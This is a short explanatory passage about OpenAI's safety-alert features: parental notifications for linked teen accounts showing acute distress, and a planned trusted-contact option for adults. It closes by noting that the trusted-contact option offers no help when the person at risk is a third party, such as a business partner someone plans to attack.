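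OpenAI handles alerts about the user's own safety differently. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a message if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. They learn only what they need to keep the teenager safe and can't read the chats. In April 2026, OpenAI also announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would alert if the adult seemed to need support. Naming a contact means agreeing in advance to give up some confidentiality, which removes much of the conflict. This wouldn't help the business partner, because a man planning to attack him is unlikely to name him as a trusted contact.
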